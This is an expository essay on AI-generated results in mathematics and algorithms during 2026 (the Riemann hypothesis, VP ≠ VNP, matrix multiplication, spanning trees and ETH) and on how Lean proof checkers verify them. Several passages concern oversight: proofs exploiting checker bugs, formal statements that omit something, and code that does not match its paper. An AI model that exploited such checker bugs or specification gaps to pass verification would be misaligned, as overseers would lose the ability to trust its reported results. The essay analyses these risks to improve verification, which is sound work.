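Suppose a person would need 10,000 hours to solve a problem by existing methods, or 2,000 hours to find a better concept and another 500 to use it. The person should look for the concept. A machine that can search with a hundredth of the effort can solve the problem by existing methods in the equivalent of 100 hours, so taking 2,000 hours to find a concept would not be worthwhile.

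The weak point is the assumption that only searching takes less effort. If the machine also needs a hundredth of the effort to find concepts, every term shrinks by the same factor and the comparison comes out as it did for the person. So the theory predicts a lag only if models are better at searching than at inventing, which is the point in dispute.

The October release is better evidence than the test on zero, but it is mixed. The 38 groups of papers that Xie examined contain many devices with no known precedent, but no new foundational theory on the scale of those that reshaped modern algebraic geometry. However, OpenAI had set the model to solve listed problems, and working on such a list creates little need to build theories. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

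If a model does produce a new abstraction, checking it will probably require a different kind of work. Alon and colleagues could fit the unit distance proof into a few pages because their readers already know what a number field is. If a proof used concepts that the model had only just introduced, somebody would have to work out what those concepts meant before anyone could judge the argument.

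## Two AI proofs checked by machine before people understood them: the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, and didn't fully understand it. By the next day, the maintainers of the software for checking such proofs had certified it. Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture in the theory of computation, also with computer-checked code. Experts accepted the unit distance result after following the argument, but they accepted these results first and still have most of the arguments to work through.

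### What the Riemann hypothesis states

The zeta function begins as a sum, which Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, builds up from scratch:

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler noticed that a product with one factor for each prime gives the same number, so the sum over all whole numbers carries information about primes. The factors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 are 4/3, 9/8, 25/24 and 49/48, which multiply to about 1.595, and the factors for the remaining primes make up the difference.

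The sum is finite only when s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis states that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2.

Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the wave grows roughly like x raised to the zero's real part. If every real part is 1/2, the error in the usual estimate stays close to √x. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate gives about 78,628. The error of 130 is well below √1,000,000 = 1,000. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of them are now theorems.

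Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which is about functions similar to the zeta function. Mathematicians use these functions to study primes grouped by remainder, such as to count the primes ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9 separately.

### Who contributed what

Alpöge's account is candid, though much of it is hard to follow. He had planned since his student days to attack the problem, and had tried to learn every tool he might recognise in it. This autumn, while combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, he found the real setting where the same tricks might work. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

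The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In that version, the problem reduces to counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution counts M times, there are at most D/M solutions. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 whose zeros each count ten times has at most 100 distinct zeros, so the equation has at most 100 solutions.

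Differentiating a polynomial shows how flat it is at a zero. The method didn't carry over to whole numbers because they have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude replaced the missing flatness with theta lifts, a known way of turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift imitates one extra count. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge says this line alone is enough to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

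He admits he has little mastery of the functions that these lifts act on. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing an AI summary that he warns might make no sense. He also credits OpenAI, whose results included an argument that he recognised as Stepanov's method without the repeated counting. The first entry in his timeline is dated 6 October, the day of OpenAI's big release. So one of the ideas behind the proof seems to have reached him through another company's AI, which makes it harder to separate human ideas from a machine's rearrangement of them.

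An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), reduces the finished argument to three steps:

1. A certain weighted sum over primes and their powers stays below a ceiling of x^(1/2 + 9ε), throughout long stretches of x that occur arbitrarily far out. This holds for every small ε.
2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would push the sum through the ceiling. If the real part were 0.6, the sum would have swings of size about x^0.6, and taking ε = 0.01 puts the ceiling at x^0.59. So no such zero exists.
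3. The zeros are symmetric about the line at 1/2, so there are none on the other side either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the ceiling, where the proof needs the chains of theta lifts and other heavy machinery, including Galois representations and bounds in the style of Iwasawa theory. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) thought, on a very early look, that the proof used "the full power of modern developments" in two of the deepest areas of number theory. Of that day's three AI-assisted results, Tao ranked this one as the least digested by people.

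Alpöge tried to produce a written version. It passed 250,000 pages, and its Theorem 1 began by stating that a number other than 1/2 must be greater or less than 1/2. A mathematician who read ten pages every working day would need about a century to finish it. He released only the computer code and a short note. The note's outline didn't help much. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the code was the only reason to take it seriously.

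### How people checked 17 million lines in a day

The code is in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A fairly small program called the kernel checks a Lean proof one inference at a time and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from the axioms and earlier steps. People used to write formal proofs by hand. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can pack, took about 20 work-years. At that pace, Alpöge's 17 million lines would have taken about 680 work-years. By September 2026, Anthropic could generate a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

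In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, eight days before the Riemann release. The questions are whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the checker.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four a day after the release. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that its theorem was the same as the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several kernels accepted an exported copy of the proof, where any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports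 his own checks on his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in an extra assumption.

Buzzard had good reason to ask about bugs. In July, Ramana Kumar had produced a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The refutation exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, yet an independently written checker called nanoda accepted it too. Paulson (2026) remarked in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed, which weakens the case for relying on several checkers.

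The response was Joachim Breitner's con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof about it under Breitner's heavy supervision, and that Lean's official kernel checked that proof. This is a bit circular, since Claude also helped write the Riemann proof. But a mistake would have to get past con-leche, its counterpart in another programming language, and checkers that third parties wrote separately. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, also reports that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. This leaves much less doubt than there is about an ordinary refereed proof.

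### The search for a readable version

Mathematicians immediately began writing readable accounts, often with AI help. Rubinstein had released a 164-page guide by 21 November and released a 265-page one the next day. It derives the hypothesis from an inequality that serves as the ceiling, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and a 300,000-line version intended to be more readable. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but does not derive the arithmetic bound.

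Jack Thorne lectured on the proof at Cambridge on 1 December, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the theatre. Three days later, Forshaw (2026) wrote in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that mathematicians were still trying to make sense of the proof.

Rubinstein and Holtz both stop at the arithmetic behind the ceiling, which seems to be where Alpöge was relying on Claude. But Sernau's compact edition is less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so much of what made the first version unreadable had nothing to do with the ideas. Alpöge expected the argument to shrink quickly, and so far he's been right. Two weeks of work is too little to conclude that people can't understand this proof.

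### VP ≠ VNP

The VP ≠ VNP conjecture is about two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a square of four numbers, with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger squares, both formulas add up products that take one number from each row and column, but half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign.

A 20 × 20 square has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. Because the signs allow much cancellation, a standard method finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. No similar shortcut is known for the permanent. The best known methods take around 2ⁿ steps for an n × n square, which is about a million when n is 20 and about 10³⁰ when n is 100.

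Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that there is no real shortcut for computing the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the two classes. VP contains the families of polynomials that can be computed with at most n^k additions and multiplications, for some fixed k. VNP contains sums of exponentially many of these. The permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, so if it lies outside VP, the two classes differ. Whether they differ is the algebraic version of the P versus NP problem, and P versus NP itself is still open.

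Anthropic's paper shows that computing the permanent takes at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations, leaving aside a constant in the exponent. Since nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), the new bound is n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3), an exponent that eventually exceeds every fixed k. It grows extremely slowly, and with logarithms to base 2 it reaches 10 only when n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Still, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, nobody in more than forty years had proved a bound for the permanent above the order of n² log n, which is hardly more than the work of reading the square's n² entries.

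OpenAI posted its proof 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's. Its bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, and it came with 440,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI almost certainly had its proof before it saw Anthropic's. Someone copying the stronger result would be unlikely to end up with a weaker one, and writing that much Lean would have taken about nine hours even at the pace of Anthropic's Fermat project. Two companies' models had therefore solved a 47-year-old problem at nearly the same time. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought their routes looked similar.

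In Aaronson's first reading, both proofs perform "some sort of highly nontrivial 'compression'" and then finish with diagonalisation, which he calls the oldest trick in the book. Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century to show that any list of endless strings of 0s and 1s leaves some string out. The missing string is built to differ from the first string in its first digit, from the second string in its second digit, and so on down the list. In the same way, a computer scientist can define a task that no program of a given size can do.

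That only shows that some task is hard, and the task may have nothing to do with the permanent. The usual way to connect them is to suppose that the permanent has a shortcut, then use it to compress a long computation into one so short that diagonalisation rules it out. Specialists had put much of their effort into a programme based on algebraic geometry and the study of symmetry, but neither proof uses that programme. According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the work went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques. Gur's assessment is consistent with Aaronson's if the new material is in the compression step.

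Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude found the result, wrote the paper and produced the formal proof, while researchers helped with the presentation. No human mathematician had checked the argument when Anthropic posted it. A specialist can get through 70 pages in weeks, so understanding lags behind the machine check mostly because people need time to read the proof. The first version of the Riemann proof was hard to understand because of its size.

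### What a proof checker leaves to people

A checker establishes that each step of a proof follows, but not that the final theorem is the one people wanted. Xena gives a small example, an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ.

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. A Lean version stated for all natural numbers is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would correctly accept a one- or two-line proof that it is false, and someone could then carelessly announce a computer-checked refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem. Checking the proof would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the statement.

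For the Riemann proof, somebody has to read about twenty lines, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through clause by clause. One clause excludes the trivial zeros; without it, −2 would be a counterexample. Another excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns zeta an arbitrary value at s = 1, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first announced version of the statement lacked this clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The clause makes no difference with the value Mathlib uses, but if that value had been 0, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false without it.

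A reader can check twenty lines instead of 17 million because the hypothesis uses old concepts that Mathlib already defines, and people had been over those definitions carefully. A model could invent any number of strange concepts inside a proof, and a reader who only wanted to know whether the theorem was true could ignore them all. But the reader would have to check any new concepts in the statement itself. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The crucial definitions for a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups take about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

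The code may also not match the paper it accompanies. OpenAI supplied Lean code for around 290 of its October theorems, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a more troubling example. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, on the equations of fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written argument. The theorem can be true and the code valid while the paper, the only part most people will read, contains a different and possibly faulty proof. Alpöge's release has no paper, so it can't have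 this problem.

### Known techniques, unreadable result

Familiar parts did not make the first version of the Riemann proof *readable by experts*. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Apart from some new ideas, such as the enormous chains, it fits the description *made of known parts* reasonably well; theta lifts and Galois representations, for example, have textbooks and specialists. But few people know all the areas it combines, and hardly anyone could hold an argument of that length in their head. The VP ≠ VNP papers end in a technique that every computer science student meets, but knowing the technique did not show anyone in advance how to get to it.

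So an overseer can't assume that an output built from familiar ideas will be intelligible. People could still check the Riemann proof without reading it. To do so, they needed an exact statement of what they wanted, short enough to inspect, and a mechanical test for whether the output met it. Both are available unusually often in mathematics. Nobody has a twenty-line definition of a safe drug or a fair contract, and the main worry in tasks like these is the Fermat mistake, where an output meets the written requirement but the requirement left something out.

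### Whether a proof has to give understanding

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that AI has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the sense that matters. They think proof is special because people know most things only from being told, whereas a proof gives a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's word. A reader can in principle check it alone. To do that, the reader has to be able to grasp the ideas and pass them on to others. They conclude that being intelligible is part of a proof's job, so a proof that nobody can follow doesn't do that job.

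The step that matters most is from "can check it alone" to "can grasp it". Someone who downloads the Lean files and runs three kernels doesn't have to take Alpöge's word for anything. They do have to trust the software and hardware, so De Toffoli and Duede could say that they have swapped one kind of testimony for another. But De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians already trust each other for results outside their own fields, and that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes. Requiring a proof to be free of trust would therefore rule out much of the published literature too, and if some trust is allowed, software that many people have tested deserves it more than a tired referee does.

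On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. It was the kind of document that De Toffoli and Duede want, and Torres notes that an expert had already spent months on it. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that readers had found problems in it with the help of AI models. An argument that people can read may still be wrong, and for a mathematician who needs to know whether the theorem holds, the unreadable proof was more useful than Masullo's draft.

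The natural reply to De Toffoli and Duede is that truth and understanding are separate goods, and a proof can deliver one without the other. Hales values mathematics above all for its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization", and a formal proof contributes to that reliability whether or not anyone enjoys reading it. The hundreds of theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis follow from a proof of it even if nobody understands why it's true. This reply seems right about what the word "proof" means, but the lack of understanding is still a loss. Within days of the unit distance proof, mathematicians were using its method on other problems because they could see how it worked. They could take very little beyond the theorem itself from 17 million lines of Lean.

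Alpöge writes that he has "just taken a step" and intends to do his best to understand the argument and explain it to others. After certifying the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities said they were looking forward to work explaining its new ideas.

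## Algorithms found by search: matrix multiplication and minimum spanning trees

People checked Claude's Riemann proof after it was finished. When a model looks for an algorithm, a computer can often test each attempt and use the results to guide the search. Google DeepMind has used this approach since 2022 to find faster ways to multiply matrices. In October and November 2026, AI models also settled two old questions about algorithms, though there is no simple test for the answers. Both answers surprised specialists, and they bear on the common assumption in computer security that a problem must be hard if clever people have failed to solve it for decades.

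### How a model searches with an evaluator

The search is a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program and an evaluator.
2. The model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes a changed version.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and gives it a score.
4. The system keeps the version if it scores well, and goes back to step 2.

The final program can be very different from anything in the model's training data, even if every proposal is a small change to something known. Suppose the final program differs from the first one by ten changes, and the model proposes each change once in a thousand tries. It would propose all ten together about once in 10³⁰ tries. But if the evaluator rewards each change separately, the loop needs about a thousand tries per change, or 10,000 in total.

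This kind of search works only if partial progress improves the score. A combination lock stays shut whether four of its five digits are correct or none are, so a thief can't improve a guess step by step. Much of the skill in building these systems lies in finding an evaluator that rewards partial progress.

Lin's distinction between a bare model and the system around it therefore matters here, because even if a model's single answers were *limited by training data*, the results of a loop containing that model might not be.

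### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

A 4×4 matrix is a square table of sixteen numbers. Each entry in the product of two such matrices is a sum of four products, so the schoolbook method takes 16 × 4 = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again to multiply each pair of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. People count only the multiplications because the entries can themselves be huge matrices, which are much harder to multiply than to add.

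DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for a matrix multiplication algorithm as a one-player game. The game starts with a table of 4,096 numbers that describes what a 4×4 multiplication has to compute. Each move subtracts a pattern that a single multiplication can produce, and the goal is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor did this in 47 moves, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. It was a game-playing network with no language model.

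FunSearch (2023) added a language model to the loop. The model wrote short functions, and the evaluator ran them to build large sets of points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, this produced a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. AlphaEvolve (2025) could rewrite longer programs. For matrix multiplication, it started from a numerical program that searches for multiplication schemes. The language model improved that program, and the improved program found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications.

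The saving is small, but it compounds when a user applies the scheme to blocks of a larger matrix, then to blocks within those blocks. For matrices with about a million rows, applying it at ten levels takes 19 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

A good deal of evidence also makes these discoveries look less impressive. Mossel cites Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, who showed that standard combinatorial search could find some of AlphaTensor's schemes. They also beat one of AlphaTensor's records within days, multiplying 5×5 matrices in the same 1 + 1 = 0 arithmetic with 95 multiplications instead of 96. After AlphaEvolve's announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed its scheme into one that doesn't need complex numbers.

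Other readers pointed out that people had known for decades how to multiply 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications. Shmuel Winograd's method from 1968 uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The product x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix, so it can be calculated once and reused across that row. Likewise, y₁y₂ can be reused down a column. A 4×4 multiplication then needs 48 products: 32 for the entries, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. But the identity assumes that y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂, which is true for numbers but generally not for matrices, so Winograd's method, unlike AlphaEvolve's, can't be applied to blocks. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications has been possible since 1968, so describing AlphaEvolve's achievement only in those terms omits what was new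 about it.

So these schemes were partly *already available*, since a specialist with ordinary search software could have found several of them. Mossel adds that nobody can judge how much an AI system contributed without seeing its failed attempts and knowing what the same researchers would have achieved without it. That seems right for AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve. *Limited by training data* is a less accurate description, because no training set contained a 48-multiplication scheme that works on blocks.

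### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight, such as distance. If the roads between three towns are 1, 2 and 3 miles long, the tree consists of the 1-mile and 2-mile roads. Otakar Borůvka published the first algorithm for finding one in 1926, and students usually meet the problem in their first course on algorithms.

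Any method has to look at every link, so the time can't grow more slowly than m, the number of links. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan reached this limit with an algorithm that makes random choices. The best guarantee without random choices was Bernard Chazelle's from 2000, which exceeded m by a factor that stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. Removing that factor was "a huge open problem for decades", according to Aaronson, whose wife Dana worked on it for about two years.

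Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed it on 23 November 2026. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas entirely, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three then verified the argument, simplified it and wrote it up more clearly.

The method rests on the rule behind the example with the towns: a link is unnecessary if cheaper links already connect its two ends. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, adapts the new technique and describes how it finds such links:

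- Each point lists its cheapest links to a fixed number of different neighbours.
- The algorithm picks a small set of points, called portals, so that every full list includes at least one of them.
- It replaces a link between two points by a link between their portals, in a much smaller network, and repeats the process there.
- If cheaper links connect the portals in the small network, and the links from the two points to their portals are also cheaper, then the original link can go.

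A simple random sampling argument shows that a small enough set of portals exists. The algorithm finds one by exhaustive search, which would normally be far too slow. But Khanna and colleagues were counting only comparisons of cost, and this search makes none. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm whose running time matches the smallest possible number of comparisons, up to a constant factor, but they couldn't say what that number was. It turns out to be proportional to m, so their algorithm runs in linear time, which no one had been able to prove for 24 years.

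This is an odd case for *already available*, because a fast algorithm was in the literature but the reason it was fast was not. The parts of the proof, such as sampling, portals and the rule about lower-weight links, are also familiar enough to fit *made of known parts*. But neither the published algorithm nor the familiar parts helped anyone see why the algorithm was fast.

The result makes little practical difference so far. L. Eriksson worked out an explicit bound of 944m comparisons four days later, and Zadeh, who used ChatGPT and the coding system Codex to develop the arguments, reduced it to 5.824m before the end of the month. For a network with a million points and ten million links, Zadeh's list of bounds gives these guarantees:

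| Method | Most comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Borůvka, 1926 | 361 million |
| Prim's algorithm with a 2012 data structure | 57 million |
| Eriksson, November 2026 | 9.4 billion |
| Zadeh, November 2026 | 58 million |

An evaluator like AlphaEvolve's could not have scored attempts at this problem, because test runs cannot show that an algorithm stays fast on every network. Showing that takes a proof, which then has to be checked. Khanna and colleagues checked the proof themselves. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), an AI-assisted paper on another textbook network problem, came with Lean files so that a computer could check its proof.

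### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The spanning tree result confirmed what many people had hoped for. A month earlier, AI had overturned something that most specialists believed.

3SAT is the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Chip design, scheduling and cryptography all produce problems that people can translate into this form (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*). Ten switches can be set in about a thousand ways, and a few hundred switches can be set in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe.

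People had found methods faster than trying every setting, but the running time still multiplied by a fixed factor with each added switch. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this is true of every method. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some constant ε above 0 such that no algorithm solves all 3SAT problems with n switches in 2^(εn) steps. Researchers then showed that hundreds of other problems must also be hard if the hypothesis is true.

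On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation, and Anthropic's own refutation has the same date. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

Ignoring the constant hidden in the O and taking logarithms to base 2, the exponent is n when n is 2¹⁶, n/2 when n is 2²⁵⁶, and n/16 when n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The exponent eventually falls below εn for every positive ε, which refutes the hypothesis, but for small ε this happens only when n is extraordinarily large.

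*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains where the square root comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns 3SAT into a large sum over a network of K nodes, in which every pair of nodes shares some bits and each node holds a table of numbers. With three nodes, this sum is a matrix multiplication. For larger networks, the algorithm rewrites the requirement that the nodes agree on their shared bits as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which is easy to compute in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process. Each level of repetition squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle and divides the work per bit by √2. Two levels therefore halve the work per bit while quadrupling the logarithm of K, so the work per bit falls like 1/√log K.

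Majdoddin also asked whether the new method was a known one in another form. With three tables or fewer, it has no advantage over the two standard approaches to such sums. With four, it takes about N^3.93 steps using the best current bounds for matrix multiplication, where N is the number of values that each pair of nodes can share, while both standard approaches need at least N⁴. Resemblance to known work can rarely be tested this precisely. The algorithm uses old tools, including a lemma that Impagliazzo and Paturi proved with Francis Zane in 2001, but its central step does something that the known methods provably can't.

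新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paper credits Claude with producing the core algorithm without human intervention and lists Claude as the only author. OpenAI checked its result in Lean, then asked Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to lead the effort to understand and publish it. According to 许, Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, so the result was not at first *readable by experts*, and the team rewrote it before release.

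Nobody will run either algorithm. Majdoddin calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method overtakes the best older ones. Even in a favourable case, with as many rules as switches and with Majdoddin's own improvements, the problem would need about 2⁴²⁰ rules, while the universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For 3SAT in general, the estimate is 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. Majdoddin also proved that a broad class of algorithms built on the same plan can't overtake the older methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, so better engineering won't make them practical.

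The damage to theory is smaller than the headlines suggested. Brunner and colleagues returned to a weaker conjecture from 1990, that 3SAT has no algorithm taking 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0. With a million switches and ε = 0.01, the exponent is about 871,000 instead of a million. They show that many of the old hardness results still hold under this conjecture, with a similarly slight loss.

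Other work has tested how widely the refutation applies. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extend the speed-up to a standard theoretical model of computers that can guess answers. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies problems to which the speed-up doesn't seem to apply, most of which require a connected solution. The natural way to write that requirement as 3SAT takes about n log n switches. Replacing n with n log n in the new running time gives an exponent larger than n, so the speed-up disappears.

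### What search has not delivered

Kulkarni built a system called Algorithmist, described in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (March 2026), that found much less. Some of its AI agents propose algorithms, prove things about them and write the code, while others review the proofs, the code and the novelty of the ideas. AlphaEvolve uses scores to improve programs, whereas Algorithmist works out a proof before it writes the program.

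Kulkarni tested it mainly on differential privacy, which adds noise to published data so that the result hardly depends on any one person's record. For extracting common phrases from private text, the agents combined two refinements of an existing method and improved its usefulness by 5 to 84 per cent on four datasets. For grouping data into clusters that people can interpret, they found a general way to make existing methods private. Kulkarni notes that one of the other clustering results may follow from earlier work. These are useful adaptations of known techniques, but much less significant than the refutation of a famous hypothesis.

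In the most striking result, the agents found a flaw in the proof behind a privacy algorithm published in 2020 and gave a counterexample with three items. A test of the code confirmed that the algorithm didn't provide the promised privacy.

Algorithmist's modest results are fair evidence that running agents in a loop doesn't by itself produce big ideas. They are weaker evidence about what models can do now, because the spanning tree result used a model released eight months later.

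In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyse theoretically whether a system that retrains its model in a loop can discover new knowledge or can only recombine what it has seen. In each round, the model generates candidates, a verifier accepts some, and the system retrains the model on those. They identify three main problems.

The first is lock-in. Suppose each round of retraining multiplies the odds of an accepted idea, relative to an undiscovered one, by e^0.1, or about 1.105. After 100 rounds, those odds have grown by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the model may never propose the undiscovered idea. Pulling the model back towards its original state in each round prevents this. If the pull is as strong as the reward in their formula, the odds never grow by more than a factor of e, about 2.7.

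False positives become more serious as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is a new truth and the verifier wrongly accepts one false candidate in 10,000. The system then collects about ten truths for each error. Once new truths fall to one in 100,000, the same verifier accepts about ten errors for each truth. A proof checker such as Lean mostly avoids this problem, but a laboratory test or a simulation may not.

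Discoveries also take increasing effort to find. Under a common assumption about how rare the remaining ones are, making D discoveries takes effort proportional to D^α, where α is greater than 1. If α is 2, making twice as many discoveries takes four times the effort.

In this model, retraining can't make the system propose anything that initially had a probability of exactly zero. Avestimehr and colleagues think that would require another mechanism, such as mutation, composition or human guidance. This restriction probably excludes very little, even though it sounds like a mathematical version of the recombination claim. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible next fragment of text, and so to every possible text, including proofs that nobody has written. In practice, it matters how small that probability is and whether an evaluator can raise it in stages. *NOVA*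 describes how discovery slows down, but it doesn't establish a limit on outputs that an overseer could rely on.

### Human failure as evidence of hardness

People believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis largely because nobody had found an algorithm fast enough to refute it. A course at MIT taught the known techniques for solving SAT, the general version of the problem, so that students could "really understand why people believe in these conjectures". The failure to find a faster algorithm is reasonable evidence for the hypothesis, but its strength depends on how likely people were to find one if it existed.

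Suppose that, before anyone looks, the chance that a fast method exists is one in two. If people would find an existing method nine times out of ten, decades of failure reduce that chance to one in eleven. If they would find it only two times out of ten, failure reduces the chance only to four in nine, so they have learned very little. The record of 2026 suggests that two in ten is closer for some famous problems. For example, few people had seriously looked for a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, and the hint they needed was probably short.

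A machine also searches differently from a person, so a problem that is hard for an expert may not be hard for a machine. Willison (2026) quotes a comment in which Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the analysis of algorithms, says he had worked on a problem for several weeks when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it.

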